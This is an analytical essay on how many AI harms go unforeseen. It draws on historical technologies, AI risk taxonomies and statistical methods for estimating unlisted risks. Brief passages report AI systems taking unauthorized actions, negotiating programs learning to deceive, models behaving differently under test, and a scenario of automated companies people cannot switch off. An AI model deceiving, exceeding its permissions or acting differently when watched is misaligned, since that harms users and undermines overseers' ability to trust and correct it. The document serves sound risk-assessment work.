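Weidinger and colleagues illustrated bad advice with a made-up exchange in which a model invents a study, with an author and year, to support violence between spouses. They were worried about the violence, and the false citation was incidental. But they also warned about false statements in general and called for people to check what a model tells them, which would catch most false citations. A generous scorer could therefore count false citations as a foreseen harm.

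Weidinger and colleagues correctly predicted cheating but gave it only one sentence, at the end of a passage about fraud and impersonation. They wrote that people might present a model's text as their own, for example in an exam. The mechanism is so simple that this sentence passes the explanation test, but it would hardly have led a school to change how it examines students.

AI safety researchers had written about systems that do not do what their designers intend, but the language-model lists did not include unauthorized actions by agents. Brundage and colleagues cited several of the safety papers as a separate subject. Weidinger and colleagues left out risks that depended on capabilities several years away and referred readers to AI safety research, though they did mention an experiment in which two negotiating programs learned to deceive without being designed to. A company that built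 its scenario set from the language-model lists would therefore have had no scenario for unauthorized actions by agents.

#### The scores

Fraud is scored "arguable" on ranking because OpenAI and DeepMind both treated it as important, but some of OpenAI's researchers had also helped to raise the alarm in 2018. False citations are also scored "arguable" because misinformation was one of DeepMind's six risk areas. Sexual images get the same score because lawyers were already debating how to help the victims.

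| Harm | Named by 2021 | Explained by 2021 | Ranked by 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| Sexual images made without consent | Yes | Arguable | Arguable |
| Emotional reliance and self-harm | Yes | Arguable | None known |
| False citations | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| Cheating in education | Yes | Yes | None known |
| Unauthorized actions by agents | Arguable | Arguable | None known |

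A strict scorer finds that the early lists failed to name two of the six harms (33%), and a generous scorer finds that they named all six. For the older technologies, the share of harms not named was 58% to 67% at introduction and 17% to 46% at mass adoption. The early lists therefore look more like those for the older technologies at mass adoption than at introduction. Between three and all six of the harms fail on ranking.

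Six harms are too few to show that people have become better at foresight. None of the six was missed, but under the formula used for the historical rate, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 41%. If the cut-off were June 2020, emotional reliance and self-harm would no longer clearly meet the naming criterion, because the DeepMind list did not exist yet.

### Attention compared with reported incidents

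Rao and colleagues studied the same problem with much more data, comparing the risks that developers mention, the risks that researchers list, and the harms reported in the news. Their data cover AI in general, so they include a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray as well as chatbots.

The study took developers' descriptions of risks from 461,181 model cards downloaded from Hugging Face in July 2024. A model card is a document in which developers describe a model they have published. Only 64,116 of the cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had left the website's template unchanged. The remaining 9,668 sections contained 37,401 mentions of risks. Researchers' descriptions of risks came from the MIT Risk Repository, which collects 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks. The record of actual harms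 came from the AI Incident Database, where volunteers had entered 869 incidents by January 2025, based on 4,406 media reports.

They then sorted everything into the same seven categories, mostly with the help of GPT-4o, a language model. The table shows the four categories where malicious use or slower social effects matter most.

| Category | Share of incidents | Share of researchers' risks | Share of developers' mentions |
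|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 22% | 17% | 4% |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 12% | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 4% | 18% | Under 2% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 2% | 7% | 0.6% |

Developers wrote mainly about bias and toxic content (44% of mentions) and technical failures and limitations (37%). These were real problems, making up 27% and 24% of the incidents respectively. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups of experts overlook malicious use and misinformation, probably because these depend on human behaviour that is hard to predict.

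The percentages measure how each group divided its attention among dangers, so they are relevant to the ranking test but hardly at all to whether a danger was named. Malicious use was only 4% of the developers' 37,401 mentions, but that is still about 1,500. The researchers' 17% is more than 160 separate entries. Anyone reading either source would have known that people might misuse AI. Because the shares must add up to 100%, a group can also appear to neglect one danger simply by writing more about another.

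Even as a ranking, the shares are rough. A danger counts ten times if a framework splits it into ten entries. Each incident counts once, whether it hurt one person or thousands. The developers' figures include duplicates, and 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others, so a few popular texts probably account for much of those figures.

The gap between researchers and incidents on malicious use, five percentage points, is also small enough for sorting errors to matter. GPT-4o sorted the incidents, while people sorted the researchers' risks, so part of the gap may come from the method. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the repository, 32 of the 967 risks, or about three percentage points, were ones it put under malicious use and people had filed elsewhere. They considered some of those choices defensible, and GPT-4o may also have made errors in the other direction. The developers'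 4% is too far below 22% to be explained by sorting differences, although someone documenting a small speech-recognition model may have little reason to discuss fraud.

The incident figures can also go out of date quickly. Overreliance made up 2% of incidents up to January 2025, and cases in which an AI system pursued its own goals made up less than 1%, so a ranking by incident count would have put both near the bottom. Since then, the Raines and most of the other families described above have sued, and companies have given agents much more access to computers.

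Waiting for more incidents may not reveal slow harms, because the database depends on news reports, which are usually about specific events. A journalist can write about one victim of a scam, but a gradual fall in, say, translators' pay has no date and no obvious victim to interview. A similar database in 1889 would have contained many reports of electrocuted linemen but nothing about coal smoke from power stations. Rao and colleagues make much the same point and regard the researchers' interest in inequality, jobs and the environment as forward-looking.

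They may be right, but the 4% figure is not enough to tell, because the share of incidents would be low whether the press under-reports the harm or the harm hardly exists. Distinguishing between these would require records that cover everyone, such as wages and employment by occupation.

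## Whether the historical rate applies to AI

People have listed the dangers of AI far more systematically than anyone listed those of electricity, cars or CFCs, which is a good reason to expect them to miss fewer harms. But most of the extra effort goes into naming harms, and by the time the older technologies were in wide use, people were failing more at ranking the harms than at naming them.

### How broad today's lists are

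The broadest list is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Rao and colleagues compared with incidents. By March 2026 it held 1,725 risks from 74 lists (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI risk repository*). In an earlier paper, *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), the same team sorted the entries into 24 kinds, from toxic content to environmental harm.

Governments have sponsored a much shorter list. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, covers eight risks: crime using AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs, and loss of human autonomy. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), had sections on 13. The 2026 edition adds human autonomy but no longer has sections on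 bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration or the gap between rich and poor countries in AI.

Bengio and colleagues deliberately limited the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they refer readers to a United Nations panel for broader concerns. The six omissions are therefore known, but most are diffuse harms, which earlier societies tended to rank too low. A company that used the 2026 edition as its complete list of risks would leave them out.

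The headings in lists of AI risks can mislead because sources define the same term differently. Bengio and colleagues call a risk "systemic" if it results from wide use of AI across society, whereas the European Union's AI Act uses the word for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

Developers keep their own lists of risks. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades such documents. One framework scored zero for justifying its exclusions because it left out nuclear and radiological risks, manipulation and the use of AI in AI research without giving a reason. It also scored zero for identifying unknown risks because it mentioned no open-ended red teaming, in which testers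 look for new dangers instead of checking a model against a fixed list. The company may do more than its framework describes, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

### Reasons to expect a lower rate

The growth of the MIT AI Risk Repository suggests that people have already named most kinds of AI risk. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries, according to the repository's *Repository Update* (2025), and the number has since more than doubled. Yet its *Repository Updates* (2024) already counted 23 kinds of risk that December, and there are now 24. The new one is probably the risk from many AI systems interacting, since the repository's description of it relies heavily on a 2025 paper. If many kinds of risk had been missing from the early lists, the later ones should have added more than one.

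Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If many species turned up only once, the survey probably missed others. According to Slattery and colleagues' percentages, at least two lists mention each of the 24 kinds, so this method would estimate that none is missing. But the lists aren't independent, so this result is only weak evidence that they are complete.

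The number of kinds of harm also depends on how the team sorts the entries. They change their categories only when entries don't fit, and in the 2025 version they could not place 13% of the 1,612 entries. Some of those may be too vague to classify, but any new kind of harm in the database could well be among them.

Warnings about AI also began unusually early. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) traces the fear of advanced machines to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and the playwright Karel Čapek in 1920. Fiction can do little more than name a harm, but in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener described how harm could arise if the purpose people put into a machine did not match what they actually want. In 1966 I. J. Good added that machines able to improve themselves might escape control. Among the thirteen historical harms, only those of the internet had warnings comparably far in advance.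 Nobody can yet tell whether the warnings about AI are correct or false alarms.

Finally, people now record incidents quickly. Two of the nine lists that the repository added in December 2025 were based on real cases, one on 499 incidents involving generative AI and the other on 135 involving chatbots. A new type of fraud can therefore get onto a list soon after it reaches the news. Quick recording will help much less with slow harms, which Rao and colleagues found to be rare in incident records.

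### Reasons to expect no improvement

Fewer people have thought about the problem independently than the number of lists suggests. Slattery and colleagues found some of the lists by following citations from others and asking their authors for suggestions. Most of the lists are loose reviews of earlier writing. As with the early language-model lists, some of the same people worked on several projects. Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, worked on the repository, both editions of the international assessment described above, and a large survey of experts.

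How much this matters depends on how little each list covers. The median list mentions 8 of the 24 kinds of risk, and the broadest mentions 19. If lists chose their subjects independently, the chance that *k* median lists would all leave out a given kind would be

(2/3)^k

This is 13% for five lists and under 2% for ten. With copying, ten lists may be worth only three or four. Ten lists can also fail on a neglected subject without any copying. Only 5% of the lists mention risks from interacting AI systems, so ten chosen at random would have a 60% chance of all leaving it out. (These percentages are not miss rates, because many lists are narrow by design and the 24 kinds are not all dominant harms.)

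Another difficulty is that AI has open-ended uses. The makers of CFC-12 at least knew people would use it in refrigerators, and the chemical behaved the same in a laboratory as in a kitchen. Bengio and colleagues report that new AI capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A test can therefore be falsely reassuring even about a danger that someone anticipated.

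Most AI safety benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) cover only familiar dangers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) classifies 210 of them by the kind of risk they examine. It lists 170 that cover risks people already understand and monitor, 33 that cover expected but poorly understood behaviour, and 5 that cover risks known in theory but overlooked in practice. Only 2 test for behaviour that nobody has foreseen.

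AI has also spread quickly. Bengio and colleagues say that people have adopted it faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week and more than half the population using AI in some countries. ChatGPT had been available for only about three years at that point, so a harm that takes five years to appear would have produced no cases by the time half the population in those countries was using AI. Electricity took around forty years to reach half of American homes, so even a harm that took a decade to appear could be noticed before most people were exposed. Fast adoption doesn't necessarily mean that harms go unforeseen, though. The internet spread in about six years, and people had foreseen both of its scored harms.

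### Longer lists and the problem of ranking

Longer lists help much less with ranking risks than with naming them. The best evidence on ranking comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), in which 272 experts rated the repository's 24 kinds of risk over three rounds and saw one another's reasons between rounds. Each expert rated the severity of risks in their own field from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

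The ratings hardly separated the worst risks, since the top five had average severities between 3.44 and 3.49. The experts thought 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if organisations and governments took no further measures. Even with practical, cost-effective measures, they put all 24 at 5% or above. These estimates would give an official limited help in choosing which few risks to work on first.

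The experts also disagreed about their main worries. When each could choose three, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th by this measure but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may be swayed by vivid risks outside their own field, or may care about things that the severity scale doesn't capture.

The scale had gaps. One of the 24 kinds was harm to AI systems themselves, if they can suffer, but none of the scale's ten areas of harm included AI systems. Several experts said their answers reflected confusion about the question, and the researchers left those results out of their main comparison. The ranking method had no way to register this risk, even though somebody had already named it. A panel that rates a fixed list also can't judge how serious a missing entry would be.

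### Fields that tried to look ahead

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at very small scales, is a useful comparison because people debated its risks early and deliberately. In *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Sutcliffe argues that the debate went badly because people discussed the risks of "nanotechnology" as a brand when they should have asked how particular new materials behave. The usual cut-off for nanotechnology, features smaller than 100 nanometres, is a very poor guide to whether a material is dangerous. A Greenpeace campaigner told her that they had "probably lost ten years because of this".

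Sutcliffe also describes how exaggerated promises distorted the search for risks. Regulators had to start from what scientists and companies said the technology would do, so they spent time on the hazards of products that did not exist. Some companies stopped mentioning nanomaterials on their packaging because they feared a backlash, which made the actual products harder to examine. Her evidence is mostly conversations and her own experience. Still, "AI" is at least as broad a label as "nanotechnology", so a list of AI risks organised around the label could waste effort in the same way.

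In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The epidemics that some people feared from escaped laboratory organisms have not happened. That outcome alone doesn't show whether the fear was a false alarm or the precautions worked.

The builders of the first nuclear bombs knew that a chain reaction could destroy a city. It was the early 1980s before scientists seriously studied whether smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. This "nuclear winter" is still a prediction, so it can't count as a dominant harm. But people recognised the immediate danger decades before the indirect one, as they had with several of the scored technologies.

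These cases suggest that people don't reliably find slow or indirect harms even when they deliberately look for them. The cases are too few and too hard to score to show how much looking helps.

### A tree with a branch for everything

One way to avoid leaving anything out is to divide up the possibilities by logic. Critch and Russell do this for harms that AI could cause to a whole society, in *TASRA* (the name is short for "a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI"). They borrow the method of fault trees, which engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system could fail. Their tree asks up to five questions:

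1. Is a single group mainly accountable for the technology? If not, the harm comes from "diffusion of responsibility".
2. Did its creators expect it to have a major impact? If not, it was "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, it was "willful indifference".
5. Were they acting for a state? The answer separates state from criminal weaponization.

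The tree is exhaustive, as Critch and Russell claim, in the sense that each question allows only yes or no, so every case falls into one of the six types. But it sorts cases only by who was responsible and what they intended, not by what the injury is.

The tree can have a correct place for a harm that nobody has foreseen, as CFCs show. A single group of companies developed the refrigerant, expected wide use and did not foresee a substantial risk, so ozone loss belongs under "worse than expected". But someone could have drawn the same tree in 1930 without suspecting any danger to the ozone layer. Much like Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other", the categories "bigger than expected" and "worse than expected" cover surprises but don't help to identify them.

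Slattery and colleagues found only 4 of their 24 kinds of risk in *TASRA*, half as many as in the median list. So a tree that covers every possible case can still include fewer specific harms than an ordinary list.

Critch and Russell recognise this limit, pointing out that a tree based on whether the day of the month is a prime number would also be exhaustive, and completely useless. They think their own tree is useful because it shows where to look, and they have a good case for this. Most research on such dangers had focused on a single AI system with the wrong goals, while their first question draws attention to harms that no single group is responsible for. An example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, although people reversed the damage.

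The same branch led them to write a story about automated companies that increasingly trade with one another. The change is so gradual that people struggle to organise against it, and by the time they agree that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to switch them off. The story describes a specific diffuse harm and its mechanism, so it would pass the naming test and arguably the explanation test. However, the harm is named only in the story, not in the tree that prompted it.

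### Which way to adjust the rate

The table gives a judgement about how each difference between AI and the older technologies should change the miss rate.

| Difference | Share of harms not named | Share of harms not ranked | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people making lists | Lower | Little change | Fairly high |
| Faster recording of incidents | Lower for acute harms, little change for diffuse ones | Lower for acute harms | Fairly high |
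| Much longer lists | Lower | Little change, or higher | Moderate |
| List-makers copying one another | Cancels part of the reduction | Little change | Fairly high, though the size is unknown |
| Faster adoption | Higher for delayed harms | Higher | Moderate |
| Open-ended uses and unreliable tests | Higher | Higher | Low |

The choice of starting rate matters as much as the adjustments to it. Chatbots have reached mass adoption in some countries, so the better historical comparison for them is the share of harms that nobody had named by mass adoption, 17% to 46%. AI agents that act with little supervision are newer, so for harms specific to them, the share that nobody had named at introduction, 58% to 67%, may be a closer comparison.

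Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disagreement over whether AI will transform society depends less on technical facts than on beliefs about how technology develops, which is a reason to be cautious about comparing AI with past technologies. Someone who expects AI to match human intelligence soon could reasonably say that refrigerants and cars are poor guides to it, while a sceptic would see no reason to treat AI as an exception. Neither view shows whether the miss rate for AI should be higher or lower than the historical rate, so the sensible response is to widen the range.

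The share of AI's dominant harms that nobody has named is probably roughly 15% to 30%, the lower half of the range for mass adoption, though a figure outside that would not be very surprising. The case for lowering the ranking figure, which is 58% to 67%, is much weaker. More people are studying AI's risks than studied those of any scored technology, but they have not yet shown that they can agree on which risks matter most.

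## Allowing for unlisted harms in an AI scenario set

An assessor can add up the expected harm from every scenario in a finished set. To allow for missing scenarios, the assessor also needs the unlisted share, the fraction of total expected harm that comes from scenarios outside the set.

The easiest mistake is to use a miss rate as the unlisted share. A miss rate counts harms, so if people missed three harms out of ten, the rate is 30% whether those three were the mildest or the worst. Converting it into a share of expected harm takes an assumption about severity. If *m* is the miss rate, and a missed harm has on average *r* times the expected damage of a listed one, the unlisted share *u* is

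u = mr / (mr + 1 − m)

The table applies this to both ends of the range suggested above for AI, 15% to 30%.

| Miss rate | Missed harms a third as severe | Equally severe | Three times as severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6% | 15% | 35% |
| 30% | 13% | 30% | 56% |

Nobody has measured *r*, and there are arguments in both directions. People look hardest for the worst dangers, which suggests the ones they miss are milder. But nobody takes precautions against a danger they haven't thought of, so it may do more damage.

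The historical rate also counts only harms that nobody had put on record. One company's list will leave out many harms that other people have named, as most published lists do. The assessor should therefore compare the set with a broad public list before applying any historical rate.

### The correction

The listed scenarios account for a fraction 1 − u of the total, so

total = listed / (1 − u)

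Suppose the listed scenarios give an expected loss of 2% a year of whatever is at stake. If unlisted harms make up a share of 0.2 of the total expected loss, the total is 2.5% a year. The total grows faster as that share rises, reaching 3.3% at 0.4, 5% at 0.6 and 10% at 0.8.

The formula is meant for expected losses. If the 2% is instead the probability of a particular catastrophe, the result is a good approximation only when the numbers are small. For example, a listed probability of 60% and a share of 0.5 would give a total of 120%, which is impossible.

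A single figure is enough if every plausible share leads to the same decision. With a limit of 6%, the product passes at all three shares. With a limit of 3%, it passes at a share of 0.2 and fails at 0.4, so the assessor should report a range. It also helps to calculate the share at which the decision changes:

break-even share = 1 − listed / limit

If the listed risk is 2% and the limit is 3%, the total risk exceeds the limit when unlisted harms make up more than a third of it. The assessor only has to judge whether the unlisted share is likely to be above a third, which is easier than estimating it exactly. The shares in the table range from 6% to 56%, so the assessor can't decide this case from history alone.

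If a form has room for only one number, the assessor should average the totals rather than the shares. When shares of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 are equally likely, the average total is 3.6%, but the formula gives 3.3% for the average share of 0.4.

### Comparing two lists

Some checks don't depend on history. Suppose two teams independently list the harms of the same product. One team lists 40 and the other 30, and 20 harms are on both lists, so together the teams have found 50. The second team found half of the first team's 40. If it was equally good at finding all the other harms, its 30 are also about half of everything there is to find. That makes a total of 60, with about 10 harms on neither list. In general, with lists of n₁ and n₂ harms that share *s*, the estimated total is

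N = n₁ × n₂ / s

Biologists call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, write that such methods were first used to estimate the size of animal populations. Software engineers adopted them in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Two inspectors look for faults in the same document, and the overlap between the faults they find helps their manager decide whether to have it inspected again.

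Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer an interval to a single estimate because an interval gives more information. For the lists of 40 and 30 harms, a standard approximation gives a total between 50 and about 70, so between 0 and about 20 could be missing from both lists.

The estimate is too low if the teams copy from each other. Suppose the second team took 5 of the 20 shared harms from the first team's list and would not have thought of them otherwise. Without those 5, the lists have 40 and 25 harms, with 15 in common. The estimated total is then 67, and the estimated number of harms on neither list rises from 10 to 17.

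The estimate leaves out any harm that neither team could have thought of. Two chemists listing the dangers of CFC-12 in 1930 might have produced identical lists, and their estimate of the number of missing harms would then have been zero.

It is also hard to decide which entries on two lists match. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort Reddit posts about AI harms into 47 subcategories, then compared these with the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository. The Reddit list fully covered 13 of the 24, partly covered 8 and left out 3. The formula estimates that 29 harms are on neither list if only full matches count as shared, and 4 if partial matches count too. Neither estimate is reliable, because the repository's kinds are broader than the Reddit subcategories and the two lists differ in scope.

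Some evidence suggests that experience can improve such estimates. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) found that a correction factor based on past experience brought the estimated number of remaining faults closer to the actual number. Software teams can calculate that factor because they eventually find most of the faults, but someone assessing AI may have to wait decades to find most of its harms.

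### Counting types of incident

A company with incident records can estimate the chance that its next incident will be of a type it hasn't seen before. If it has sorted 400 incidents into types, and 12 types have occurred exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is 12/400, or 3%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) gives the general formula as f₁ / n, where f₁ is the number of types seen once and *n* is the sample size.

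If you set aside each incident in turn and look for its type among the other 399, only the 12 one-off incidents have no match. This method works because those 12, or 3% of the incidents, would have been new to somebody who had seen all the rest.

A developer who recalculates the figure after every test, and stops when it looks good, is likely to stop at a result that looks good by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it. The developer chooses a tolerance, such as 1%, and tests until the limit falls below it. On records of real sessions with coding agents, their limit was tighter than a standard Good-Turing limit that made no allowance for repeated checking.

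The guarantee holds only if the test sessions are a random sample of how people will use the system after release, or differ from one in a known way. Li and colleagues also point out that nobody can set a useful limit before collecting data, because a system might have a huge number of possible failures, each so rare that testing hardly reduces the chance of meeting a new one.

These methods are much weaker for the harms that matter most. The 3% is a share of incidents, not damage. If an incident of an unseen type does 100 times as much damage as a familiar one, that 3% accounts for about 76% of expected harm under the severity formula. Rare failures may also be missing from the records. Pal and colleagues offer a version that weights each type by its consequences, but using it requires knowing the consequences of types that nobody has seen.

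New harms violate the assumption that the past is a fair sample of the future. For example, incidents with chatbots that only answer questions are a poor guide to the harms from agents that can spend money. Slow harms may never be recorded as incidents, in which case they affect neither number in the formula.

The estimate also depends on how people sort and count incidents. Pal and colleagues note that merging categories can only make the gaps look smaller. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many as an unsettled question. If 200 of the 400 incidents were repeats of one failure, and the company recorded them as a single incident, 13 of the 201 incidents would be one-off types and the estimate would rise to 6.5%.

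### Nuclear practice

The guidance that Drouin and colleagues wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has detailed rules for leaving known risks out of an analysis. An analyst can drop a hazard that is physically impossible at the site, such as an avalanche in a desert. To drop a possible accident sequence, the analyst has to show it contributes less than 1% of the core damage frequency (the expected rate of accidents that damage the reactor core) from that type of hazard. All the dropped sequences together must contribute less than 5%.

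The combined limit stops analysts from getting a large risk past the 1% test by dividing it into smaller ones. If an analyst split a sequence that contributes 8% into ten that contribute 0.8% each, each would pass the 1% test, but together they would still fail the 5% test, which takes precedence.

If an omission could affect the decision, the plant's owner can extend the analysis or narrow the request. For example, an owner with no model of fires can limit a proposed change so that it doesn't affect any equipment used against fire. An AI company could likewise keep a product away from children until its scenario set covers them, or release an agent without the ability to make payments if nobody has analysed what happens when it can.

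To allow for unknown omissions, Drouin and colleagues rely partly on how far the risk is below the limit. They treat a risk as "well below" a limit when it is about a tenth of the limit or less, and they ask for more justification as it gets closer. By the break-even formula, if the listed risk is a tenth of the limit, unlisted risks could make up 90% of the total before the total exceeded the limit. That margin would have covered even the gap in the Space Shuttle's calculated risk before the Challenger accident. Even when a risk is well below the limit, the regulator's staff check that the owner will monitor performance and can detect a decline in time.

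The 5% rule is harder to borrow, because it presupposes a total that engineers have some reason to trust. Few AI assessments have one.

### Making the list longer

The easiest way to find extra scenarios is to look at what has already gone wrong elsewhere. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that compares a new product with 2,034 past AI incidents. The tool matches them on eight features, such as the technology and the intended users, and on the wording of their descriptions. It then shows the five most relevant incidents and drafts a scenario in which something similar happens with the new product.

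In tests judged mostly by a language model, the tool's choices of incidents beat those of a simpler method 86% of the time. This shows that the incidents looked relevant, but not that the tool finds harms an assessor would have missed. Comments from 21 people who tried the tool led Tang and colleagues to add 13 features they had overlooked in their original list of eight, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards.

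Public commentary can reveal harms that never become news. Rowe and colleagues used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and it classified 575,000 as being about AI harms. The resulting list included grief when a company discontinues an AI companion, unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms, and the burden of employers adopting AI too early. None of these is in the MIT repository's list of kinds of harm.

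Reddit users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. In a manual check, about 30% of the posts the model selected were not about AI harms. The list also lacked abstract dangers such as the centralisation of power. More seriously for this purpose, the researchers built their categories from the 20,000 most common of about 43,000 concepts. That makes sense for a summary of what people complain about, but an assessor looking for unlisted harms should also read a sample of the rare concepts.

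Outside reviewers can add what the developers don't know about a field. Kristian Hammond, who directs CASMI, an AI safety research centre at Northwestern University, suggests in *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm* that the makers of a tool for journalists should ask journalists to write scenarios of good and bad outcomes. He also suggests changing an assumption about the business and seeing which harms disappear. For example, Facebook would have less reason to keep people on the site if it charged a subscription, which shows how addiction follows from a business that depends on attention.

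Reviewers should write their own list of harms before they see the assessor's. This makes them less likely to follow the assessor's headings, and it gives the assessor a second list for the Lincoln-Petersen estimate without extra work. The earlier questions about diffuse harms are useful prompts for both lists.

Adding scenarios should usually reduce the unlisted share. Suppose the listed risk is 2% and the unlisted share is 0.4, for a total of 3.3%. If reviewers then add scenarios worth 0.5%, the listed risk becomes 2.5%. An assessor who keeps the share at 0.4 gets a total of 4.2%, which counts the new scenarios twice, once on the list and once in the allowance. To keep the total at 3.3%, the assessor would have to lower the share to 0.25. The total should rise only if the reviewers found more than the assessor had expected.

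### What to do about the remainder

Some harms will stay off the list, so the assessor also needs a plan for noticing them that doesn't rely on automated monitoring alone. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. They add that companies may be unable to detect incidents with widely spread effects unless the people affected report them. The plan therefore needs a complaints channel that somebody reads. Near misses are worth recording too, but AI has no widely adopted system for collecting them.

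Releasing a product in stages limits the damage from a harm that nobody listed. If 10,000 people use it for a month and none suffers a given visible injury, the monthly rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. Expanding to 100,000 people then risks about 30 injuries a month at most, while going straight to 10 million would risk up to about 3,000. Staging helps only with harms that appear before the next stage begins, so it does little about harms that are delayed or that arise only when many people use the product.

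The assessor should also decide in advance what will reopen the scenario set. Reasonable triggers include:

- an incident or near miss that fits none of the scenarios
- a new ability, such as access to payments
- a new group of users
- a tenfold increase in the number of users
- a fixed date, so that slow harms get attention even if nothing has happened

Legal reporting rules are too narrow to serve as the only trigger. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already occurred, which leaves out near misses.

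### Is the allowance false precision?

A report that makes no allowance for unlisted harms in effect sets their share of the total risk at zero, and the historical cases support zero less than almost any other value in the range. Kaplan and Garrick allowed for an "other" row for much the same reason. Nobody knows the actual share, so a critic can fairly say that any allowance is invented, and would have good reason to reject a report that gave the total risk as precisely as 3.47%. Rounded figures and a range, with the uncorrected total alongside, would let readers see how much of the result is judgement.

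Allowing for unlisted harms can change which of two options looks safer when one is less familiar than the other. If they are equally familiar, the allowance multiplies both risks by the same factor and their order stays the same. But suppose a novel system has a listed risk of 2% and an established one has 3%. If unlisted harms make up 60% of the novel system's total risk and 20% of the established system's, the totals are 5% and 3.75%, which makes the established system the safer choice.

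That example also shows how easily someone could pick a share to get the answer they want. A company can make this harder by asking people outside the product team to set the range before anyone adds up the listed risks.
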